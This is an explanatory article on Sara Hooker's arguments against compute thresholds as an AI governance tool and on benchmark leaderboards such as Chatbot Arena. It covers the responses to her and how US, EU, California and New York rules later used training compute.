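# Sara Hooker's X account on compute thresholds and benchmark reliability

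## Sara Hooker, her X account and the two measures she criticizes

Sara Hooker is a machine-learning researcher who led the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere and now runs Adaption Labs, a startup in San Francisco. She posts on X as @sarahookr. In AI policy and evaluation, she is known for criticizing two measures used to judge AI models. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union chose it to identify models that deserve extra scrutiny. In her solo essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that it is a poor guide to risk. The other measure is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking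 favored a few large companies. Hooker is the last of that paper's thirteen authors.

### From Google Brain to Adaption Labs

Hooker grew up in Mozambique and other African countries, according to *Sara Hooker*, AI Engineer's 2026 conference biography. She founded Delta Analytics, a nonprofit that connects technical specialists with organizations that lack them. She then worked at Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind, and earned a doctorate at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal.

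In some of her research from those years, Hooker studied what a neural network loses when engineers make it smaller. A network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Engineers can delete many of these after training with little change in overall accuracy, but performance on rare examples can drop sharply. In slides for a 2025 lecture, *The changing space of optimization*, Hooker cites ResNet-50, an image classifier that loses about 3 percent of its performance when certain methods remove 90 percent of its weights. She infers that most of a large model's size goes into learning a small and atypical slice of the data, at enormous cost, and much of her later skepticism about scale starts from this inference.

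Her best-known work from her time at Google is an essay, *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). The title is her name for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the pieces by 1989, including backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change after an error, but the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker attributes the delay to hardware. An ordinary CPU handles complicated instructions well but passes data to and from memory through a single channel, whereas a neural network consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which many simple processors can share. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, happened to work that way. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000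 CPU cores to classify cats in images, and a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

She finds the same pattern in software, where the programming languages LISP and Prolog made logical rules easy to write but neural networks awkward to write. She thinks the pattern persists. Capsule networks, designed to fix some weaknesses of standard image models, run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on the specialized chips now in common use. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design chips for models that are already commercially successful.

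Hooker concedes that the thesis is hard to test because nobody can rerun history to see whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Neural networks make a good example because they eventually succeeded, whereas an idea that never recovered from bad luck looks much like a bad idea.

Hooker retells the GPU story in the 2024 essay, in places almost word for word, but she now uses the cat classifiers to illustrate a jump in "compute" rather than "efficiency", as she did in 2020. The example opens her account of how the field came to believe that bigger is better. If scaling succeeded partly because the chips suited it, the link between size and ability may hold only for one period of computing, and a law that relies on the link would have the same weakness.

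In 2022 she became the first head of Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab, later renamed Cohere Labs. Its largest project was Aya, a family of multilingual models. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, writes that 3,000 computer scientists from 119 countries collaborated on it and got strong results in neglected languages from fairly compact models. She left Cohere in 2025 and founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, who had run Cohere's work on inference, the stage at which a finished model answers users.

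### What she posts

Hooker uses her X account to announce her work. She posted a thread there about the Arena paper in the spring of 2025. Later that year, she introduced Adaption Labs in a post and described its subject as "adaptable intelligence", according to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*.

For what she actually argues, the papers are the better source, and a thread is mostly a pointer to them.

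### Counting the arithmetic

Computers do most of the work of training a model in floating-point arithmetic, which can handle numbers that aren't whole. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the total number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. People often confuse it with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second. Hooker grants in the essay that the count has an advantage for regulators, because it stays the same whatever hardware the developer uses.

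In practice engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments into which software splits the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

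The rule also gives the amount of training text when the compute and parameter count are known. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, estimates the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that figure by 6 and by the model's 405 billion parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Many developers publish neither number. For models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, Epoch AI inferred the compute from test scores, since models with more training compute tend to score higher. When it tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is acceptable for drawing a trend but can cause problems when applying a legal limit. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the EU's threshold.

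The count covers only training and excludes inference-time compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Hooker emphasizes this omission in the essay.

### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold is a rule that places legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required extra reporting from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate other models.

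The tenfold difference between the two main thresholds affects how many companies they cover. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that a training run would cost roughly $10 million at the EU's threshold and $100 million at the American one. Very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on one run by then. Many companies had spent $10 million, and Clark guessed that France's Mistral was among them. He expected the EU to end up regulating more companies than it had planned for.

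Compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and what it can do as a proxy for the harm it might cause. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a critical primer for policymakers, grants that training compute is quantifiable, that outsiders can verify it, and that developers often know it early in a model's development. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test. The dispute is over how reliable the two proxies are, and whether they are becoming less reliable.

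### Benchmarks, leaderboards and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Traditional benchmarks have fixed questions and an answer key. In ImageNet, a model labels photographs, and in MMLU, it answers multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their results. Singh and colleagues point out that leaderboards influence research directions and funding decisions, so a distorted one can misdirect a good deal of work.

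Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organizers use many such votes to estimate each model's Arena score, a rating that accounts for the strength of its opponents, much as chess ratings do. The site met a need because multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how well a chatbot drafts a letter or explains a bug, and because people bring new questions every day. Its ranking soon became the one that companies and journalists cited.

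Hooker and her co-authors apply Goodhart's law to both measures. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and his own version, which Singh and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, concerns statistical regularities that collapse when someone tries to use them for control. Once a reward or penalty depends on a number, people look for the easiest way to move it, which may leave the underlying quality unchanged.

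Developers facing a compute threshold want a low number and can get one by improving the model in ways the count leaves out, while developers on a leaderboard want a high number and can get one by learning what voters like. When Hooker wrote the 2024 essay, no deployed model had reached the American threshold, so she was using Goodhart's law to predict what would happen, based on loopholes in the rules. The Arena paper covers what companies had already done. Goodhart's law alone cannot settle either case, because it doesn't predict how quickly a measure becomes less useful or how useful it remains.

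In the 2024 essay, Hooker proposes replacing the single compute figure with an index of several measures. She suggests including a ranking of models by the quality of their open-ended answers, for which she cites work by the organizers of Chatbot Arena. The following spring, however, she and her co-authors called the Arena's rankings unreliable in their paper.

### Her commercial interests

Cohere had a stake in both disputes. It published its primer on thresholds in July 2024, the same month as Hooker's essay, and referred readers to the essay for technical detail. Cohere colleagues and outsiders such as Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner commented on her drafts, and she writes that she sought out people who disagreed with her.

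It is harder to say where Cohere's interest lay. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and none is Cohere's, though it could not confidently rule out another 22. Cohere was still close enough to the EU's line for it to matter, since by the rule of thumb, a model the size of its Command A, which Hooker's slides put at 100 billion parameters, would cross it at about 17 trillion training tokens. But a company just under a fixed line benefits from it, because the duties fall on its larger rivals. Hooker prefers a dynamic threshold that changes as new models are released and covers the top 5 to 10 percent on a risk index. That could well have caught a small and capable Cohere model that the fixed line missed. And in July 2025 the company announced, in *Secure and responsible AI for Europe*, that it intended to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. So a wish to escape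 regulation does not explain the essay very well.

Advertising is a better candidate. Cohere sold compact models, so it benefited from the claim that small models can beat large ones. Hooker's examples often come from her own lab. In the essay, Aya 23 with 8 billion parameters outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. In the lecture slides, Aya Expanse with 32 billion outperforms Llama 3.1 with 405 billion on a leaderboard run by Scale AI. This doesn't make the comparisons false, but she could have chosen other examples, and her employer gained from these. The slides also show that the largest models tend to rank higher on Chatbot Arena, which counts against her argument.

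Cohere competed on the Arena. Singh and colleagues disclose that some of them had submitted five Cohere models to it, from Command R in March 2024 to Command A a year later. They say the study began when one of these models seemed to appear in fewer votes than its proprietary rivals. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its lab, and the others came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

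Her own company, Adaption Labs, has had the larger stake since 2025. It raised $50 million in seed funding on what Kahn calls a bet against the industry's belief in bigger models. One of its ideas is "gradient-free learning", which changes how a model behaves while it is answering, without changing its weights. Its AutoScientist product tunes both the training data and the training recipe toward a customer's goal, and AI Engineer's *AI model training and adaptive data* notes that customers can download the resulting weights. Mozilla Ventures, one of the company's investors, makes the pitch in terms close to the essay's. Its *Everything Intelligent Adapts* promises performance gains of 5 to 20 times with a fraction of the compute, the same range Hooker had cited in 2024 as a reason to distrust thresholds.

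Hooker was known as an opponent of pure scaling while still at Google, and both papers came out before Adaption Labs existed, which makes a commercial motive for them less likely. There is more reason to suspect one in a 2026 post about the limits of scale, because she now sells the alternative.

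## The 2024 essay against compute thresholds

Hooker released the essay as a preprint on 8 July 2024 and revised it on 30 July. She argues that a count of training operations is, for the most part, neither a useful guide to a model's risk nor a sensible basis for a fixed cut-off, though she would keep compute as one measure among several. In February 2025 she reposted a message on Bluesky that introduced the essay by asking whether more compute means greater risk.

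Hooker grants that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more of the rare items in their training data, which can include private information. But she points out that these effects already appear far below 10^25 FLOP. The drafters of the American order and the EU act never explained why they set their thresholds at 10^26 and 10^25. She calls both thresholds precautionary because they target abilities that future models might have, and she worries that governments short of technical staff will neglect the models already in use.

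### Small models, by parameters and by compute

Hooker argues that a given amount of compute produces more ability every year. Cleaner data is one reason, because a model that skips duplicates and junk needs fewer operations to reach the same level. In one project in her 2025 slides, she and her colleagues beat their baseline with as little as 30 percent of the original training text. Another reason is post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or train it on people's preferences between answers. These steps improve the model a great deal while adding little to the total number of operations.

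A new architecture, the basic design of the network, can completely change the relationship between compute and performance. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters to every part of an image, so they need far fewer parameters than a network that learns each region separately. A forecast of the returns to compute made before convolutional networks became dominant in 2012 would have been useless afterwards. Hooker expects another such change.

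Her evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on fixed tests. Over two years, the best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent. A growing number of large models scored below the best small one. For example, Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters.

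These comparisons are by parameters, whereas the laws count operations. The difference matters because developers now train small models on enormous amounts of text. The rule of thumb for training compute gives these estimates from the developers' published token counts:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 7% |
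| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 38% |
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 366 billion | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 4% |

Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but used only about five times the compute, so that example still holds, but is weaker. BLOOM used less compute than Llama-3 8B, so the law, which measures size by compute, would rank Llama-3 8B as the larger model. Hooker herself compares BLOOM with Aya 23 8B, which would also have used more compute than BLOOM if it was trained on more than about 8 trillion tokens.

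All three models in the table are also well below 10^25 FLOP, so neither law's threshold applies to any of them. A stronger test would compare two models on either side of a threshold, with the weaker model above it. Her Falcon example does meet that test for a stricter proposed rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). That rule would have banned Falcon 180B but allowed Llama-3 8B, the better model, under monitoring.

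Hooker's slides include the best pair of models for testing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Aya Expanse 32B beat Llama 3.1 405B on Scale AI's leaderboard. Llama's training compute was almost four times the threshold, while Aya's was almost certainly below it, since Aya would have needed some 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. But Aya won on multilingual ability, which is not what worries the lawmakers behind these thresholds.

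### What the count misses

Two models with the same training compute can differ because one uses more compute to produce each answer. It may draft several replies and keep the best, write out its reasoning step by step, or look things up in a database. Some models can accept whole books in a prompt, and Hooker notes that a user could supply sensitive biological data this way. Almost none of this adds to the model's training compute.

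She cites an estimate that such techniques improve performance by 5 to 20 times. That wording can't be quite right, since a model that already answers a tenth of a test's questions correctly can improve its score at most tenfold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) cite the same study and describe the gain as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. At the top of that range, Llama-3 8B would perform like a model trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. But developers of large models use the same techniques, so the gains raise the performance expected from any given amount of training compute without necessarily changing which models are ahead.

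Hooker puts distillation under the same heading, although it happens in training. A large "teacher" model generates text that a small "student" model learns from, and the student's compute total leaves out the compute the teacher used. She says thresholds completely ignore such gains, but that is too strong for the EU's AI Act. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the cumulative total, as Heim and Koessler point out. They would rather count only the main training run. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as that run, and the highest figure they knew of was 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model.

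The count is also ambiguous for a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion for any one token, so the rule of thumb gives a total 23 times higher if it includes them all. Hooker recommends including all the experts, while a literal count of the operations performed would give the lower figure. A regulator could remove the ambiguity by specifying which method to use.

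Compute is harder to count in other cases. Some developers average the weights of several separately trained models, and it is unclear whether the result has the compute of one model or of all of them. A product may pass a request through a chain of modest models that are riskier together than apart. Developers also continue training models that someone else released, perhaps without knowing how much compute was already used. The rules also differ on low-precision integer arithmetic. The American order treated an integer operation like a floating-point one, although it usually accomplishes less, while the EU's text mentions only floating-point operations, which might let a developer leave integer operations out.

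Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method for measuring compute, but they think the details are not critical because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold difference in the count equals about six months of growth. But for a developer near the threshold, that difference determines whether the law applies.

Hooker's example from biology was xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that exceeded the American order's 10^23 threshold for biological models about sixfold. Many other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, yet these models did not seem decidedly more dangerous than earlier ones. Developers could also easily avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set, which put a model under the general threshold, a thousand times higher. Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b can both model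 biological sequences, but probably neither would have counted as a biological model.

### Predicting abilities from scale

To choose a compute threshold well, a regulator would need to know roughly what models trained with that much compute can do. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to past training runs that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token. Hooker argues that they are much less reliable for predicting particular abilities, some of which improve erratically or seem to appear all at once. Researchers often fit these formulas to fewer than 100 models. She allows exceptions, such as code generation, which has scaled fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. But lawmakers have to plan several years ahead, and scaling laws are least reliable when extrapolated far beyond the data.

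Later research partly supports Hooker. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report that some studies find clean trends after transforming the score, while others find abilities that emerge suddenly or get worse with scale. By contrast, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that developers can realistically attain after post-training with a given pre-training budget. On four of six tasks, this upper boundary stayed fairly stable over time and followed compute closely. The boundary is closer to what a regulator needs than an average model's score, because the worry is what a skilled developer could do with the budget. Neither paper shows how much training compute makes a model able to help with a weapon, so Hooker's objection to the choice of 10^25 or 10^26 still holds.

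### A threshold that moves

Fixed limits suit quantities that barely change from year to year, such as birth weights, but Hooker argues that AI models change far more. She therefore proposes a dynamic threshold that would cover the models scoring in the top 5 to 10 percent on a risk index each year. Besides compute, the index would include tests for the specific dangers regulators fear, and regulators could rank biological models separately from other models. She also wants a technical standard for counting FLOP.

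Under a percentile threshold, if developers released 1,000 models in a year, regulators would examine 50 to 100 of them. Regulators could hire staff for that number in advance, which Hooker thinks would help new safety institutes. Developers would be worse off, because they would have to finish a model, test it and wait for everyone else's results to learn whether it was covered, whereas with a fixed threshold they can estimate compute before training by multiplying parameters by tokens. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a separate model, or fifty lightly modified copies of one strong model could fill most of the list.

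A model's rank also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If 200 of the 1,000 models could help someone build a weapon, a 10 percent rule would miss at least half of them, and if none could, it would still flag 100. The cutoff also rises as the field improves. A model with the abilities of this year's top tenth may be average in two years without having become any safer, and a rule based on rank would then no longer cover it. Hooker complains that small, capable models like these escape compute thresholds.

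Her precedents suggest different ways to adjust a threshold. The EU sets its poverty-risk line at 60 percent of median income, which makes sense because poverty in that sense is relative. The US government adjusts a dollar limit on consumer credit for inflation, which keeps the limit's real value constant. The second seems the better model for AI. Regulators would adjust the threshold for how much ability a unit of compute yields, and on Hooker's own evidence they would have to lower it over time. Heim and Koessler discuss a measure of this kind, "effective compute", and judge it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. They also see reasons for raising a threshold, for instance if models above it turn out to be fairly harmless.

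### The case for a crude first filter

Lennart Heim, whom Hooker thanks for comments on her drafts, answered her directly with Leonie Koessler. Both were then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They accept some of her points but say that she lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately. They see a threshold as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it has to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should generally determine which safeguards it needs.

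For that job, measuring early matters more than measuring precisely. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a training run of 10^25 operations would occupy about a thousand of them for a year. A developer can calculate this before starting, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a threshold keeps most small firms out of scope. A developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model.

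Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* bases its case for thresholds on where new dangers will first appear. Small models sometimes beat larger ones, but the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. A small model can beat last year's large one and still be behind this year's. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, courts and regulators might use training compute to judge a system's risk even without a formal threshold, so repealing a threshold would not necessarily end the use of compute as a proxy for risk.

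Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, that some models trained with little of it could be dangerous, and that regulators should update thresholds and combine them with other measures. They disagree with her about how much it matters that thresholds miss some models. Hooker regards a capable model below the threshold as evidence that thresholds are failing. Heim and Koessler would leave some of those models to other rules, and they expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

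### "On the Slow Death of Scaling"

During 2025 Hooker widened the argument from regulation to the whole field. In a keynote at the University of Toronto that May, she asked whether bigger is better and whether compute should be the basis for governing AI risk. According to The Varsity's *Is bigger better?* (2025), she said that doubling, which the student paper took to mean doubling compute, brings "a measly two percentage points" of performance. Her slides from that year instead show a gain of 2 points for almost double the weights. That figure comes from a 2018 study of image classifiers, so it is weak evidence about today's language models.

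Late that year she published a second essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. A summary by the course provider DAIR.AI shows that she reused the Falcon and BLOOM comparisons, so the difficulty about parameters and compute applies here too. She also argued that future gains will come from inference-time compute, synthetic data that developers can shape as they go, and better interfaces between people and models. She wrote that the belief in scale had marginalized universities in research and led companies to stop publishing. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, noted that the essay appeared as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to AI hardware. Dubach, an investor, thought she was either early to a major insight or about to be "very publicly wrong".

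Reasoning models are the obvious test, because they gain much of their ability by writing long chains of thought before they answer. On some science and mathematics tests, this has raised scores as much as about ten times more training compute would. Ruiloba Portilla, who did his study on a MIRI fellowship, grouped models by training compute and compared the best in each group at different answer lengths. The groups with more training compute scored higher at every length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models at 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models at 10^25 reached with 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but his token counts differ by about 14 times.

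At either figure, a developer can stay under a threshold by a factor of ten and make up the difference by using more compute when the model answers. That would be expensive for a company serving millions of people, but someone who needs a single dangerous answer could easily afford it. Scores level off beyond a certain output length, although that length has been growing on most tests. Larger models also tend to gain more from each extra token on hard tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which had a ninth of the training compute. The data are observational, and groups of models that differ in compute probably differ in age and engineering too. Still, the data suggest that inference-time compute makes training compute a less reliable guide, though still a useful one.

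Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about a possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, which extends Hooker's point about distillation. A model given a long time to think could write training data for a better model of the same size, which could then write even better data. He found no direct evidence that companies have completed this cycle. But the cost of running one standard set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, so producing such data is quickly becoming cheap.

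Whether small models are catching up depends partly on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares frontier models with low-budget ones on two related measures. The first is the chance of completing a task of fixed length, such as one that takes a person an hour. That chance can't exceed 100 percent, so models that improve more slowly eventually get close to the leader. The second is the length of task a model can handle, which has no ceiling, so a steady difference in growth rates keeps widening the gap. Hooker's leaderboard scores are of the first kind, so some of the catching up she found would have happened on any fixed test, however far ahead the largest models were on harder work.

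In February 2026 she told Fortune that most labs wouldn't quadruple the size of their models each year, because of "saturation in the architecture". She may well be right about parameters. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking by about 40 percent a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, as developers train them on more text to make answers cheaper. But a model can shrink in this sense while its training compute rises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training frontier systems at hundreds of millions of dollars and finds that developers and investors still use scaling laws to guide large investments. The report's one example supporting Hooker is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued. The company may have decided that the extra scale wasn't worth the money, but the model had improved about as much as the scaling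 laws predicted.

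## What lawmakers did with compute thresholds after the essay

When Hooker released her essay in July 2024, the United States and the EU each had a compute threshold in law, and California's legislature was debating a bill that would add a third. The EU kept its threshold, but the American one lasted less than seven more months. California's governor vetoed that state's bill and a year later signed another that also relies on training compute.

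| Rule | Compute figure | What else counts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Nothing, in the interim rule | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Other grounds for designation | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue, for the heavier duties | Signed September 2025 |
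| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Signed December 2025, with amendments |
| US executive order, June 2026 | None | Classified tests of cyber ability | Voluntary framework |

### Washington drops the number

In his 2023 order, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly (Federal Register, 2023). The order's limits of 10^26 and 10^23 operations applied only until the Secretary did so. Compute was the sole test in the meantime, but a company that crossed a limit only had to tell the government about its training plans, its security, who held the model's weights, and how the model had done when testers tried to draw out dangerous behavior. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed,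 a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He revoked many of Biden's orders that day, so the revocation is weak evidence that anyone in his administration had a view on compute thresholds. One of the Biden administration's last acts was to issue an export-control rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which still used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the models it controlled, as Kumar and Manning note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

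The federal framework of June 2026 doesn't use compute, even as a first filter. The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who join the voluntary framework can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

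This is closer to the tests in Hooker's proposed risk index, but it has a drawback that a compute threshold avoids. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that without a defined standard, and with a classified record, a developer can do little to challenge a decision. Under the 2023 order, a developer could at least calculate whether its model crossed the threshold. A voluntary scheme can also work without a filter because developers submit their own models, but a mandatory one would need some way to choose which models to test.

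### California vetoes one threshold and adopts another

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive fine-tuned versions of those models. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote a broader draft from May 2024. It covered any model with enough training compute to match, on common benchmarks, what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. The compute needed to qualify would therefore have fallen as training became more efficient. This would have addressed one of Hooker's main complaints, but legislators replaced the clause with the figures above.

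Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. He feared that a law aimed only at the most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, for example in critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

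Transformer published its defense of thresholds the following month. The article, like Heim and Koessler, treats a threshold as a filter for choosing which models to test. Without one, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which the largest companies could afford but many startups couldn't. Some alternative measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release. The article concedes that compute thresholds do little about non-consensual sexual images or racial bias. For reasoning models, it suggests counting inference compute as well, or covering models with abilities similar to those above the threshold, which it calls "a bit of a fudge".

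The point about testing costs is aimed at critics who would abandon thresholds altogether. Hooker wouldn't, but it is also a problem for her proposal. Her risk index depends on test results from many models, so regulators would probably want a cheap way to choose which models to test, and compute is the obvious candidate.

After the veto, a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley studied the question for Newsom. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model's test results and its impact on society. The group put fit with the law's purpose first, but also considered how early and easily regulators could measure each threshold. It concluded that regulators should not use training compute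 alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first screen. The group found test results and impact more promising for safety rules, but doubted that anyone yet knew which tests to trust.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill, also by Wiener, as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations. The law covers developers based on compute, using the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. Covered developers with revenue above $500 million are classed as "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) therefore advises companies to check both their models and their revenue. Newsom had questioned the use of both cost and computation as measures in his veto, and the new law dropped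 only cost.

The law also covers companies that have only "initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Such a rule requires a measure that developers know in advance. The revenue test fits less well with the working group's advice. The group warned against ordinary measures of company size, since a small firm such as DeepSeek can build an influential model while a huge firm may only be trying AI out. SB 53 avoids burdening huge firms that are only trying AI out, because revenue matters only for companies that already meet the compute threshold. But a small firm with a very large model still has lighter duties.

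New York's legislature used both compute and cost thresholds in the RAISE Act, much as California's had in SB 1047. The version it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million of compute, which partly addresses Hooker's complaint that compute counts miss distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

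### Europe keeps its presumption

The EU AI Act's legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold based on their number of parameters, training data, energy use, benchmark results or reach, including whether they have at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold, and the Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

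The act therefore already uses several measures of risk and lets officials adjust the threshold, both of which Hooker recommends. But it is dated 13 June 2024, less than four weeks before she released the essay, so the legislators can't have taken either idea from the essay.

In guidelines published in July 2025, a year after Hooker's essay, the Commission used training compute for more decisions than it had before the essay. It treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule addresses a gap Hooker had described, in which developers continue training a model that someone else released.

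### How many models the thresholds catch

Hooker wrote in 2024 that no deployed model had reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list still had no model known to exceed it when Pistillo and Villalobos consulted the list on 30 December 2024, and about 20 models above 10^25. By April 2025, according to Kumar and Manning, an estimated 2 models exceeded 10^26 and about 30 exceeded 10^25. Trump had revoked the order by then, so it may never have applied to a publicly released model, although it also required companies to report planned training runs.

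Cohere overstated her point in its policy primer, writing that existing models were unlikely to meet current training compute thresholds, which included the EU's 10^25 FLOP. In Kumar and Manning's data, four models had already passed that level by the end of 2023. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, was trained with about five times that amount.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would exceed each threshold through 2028. They projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and divided the part used for training among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's ranges, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning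 had fitted the method to data from those years.

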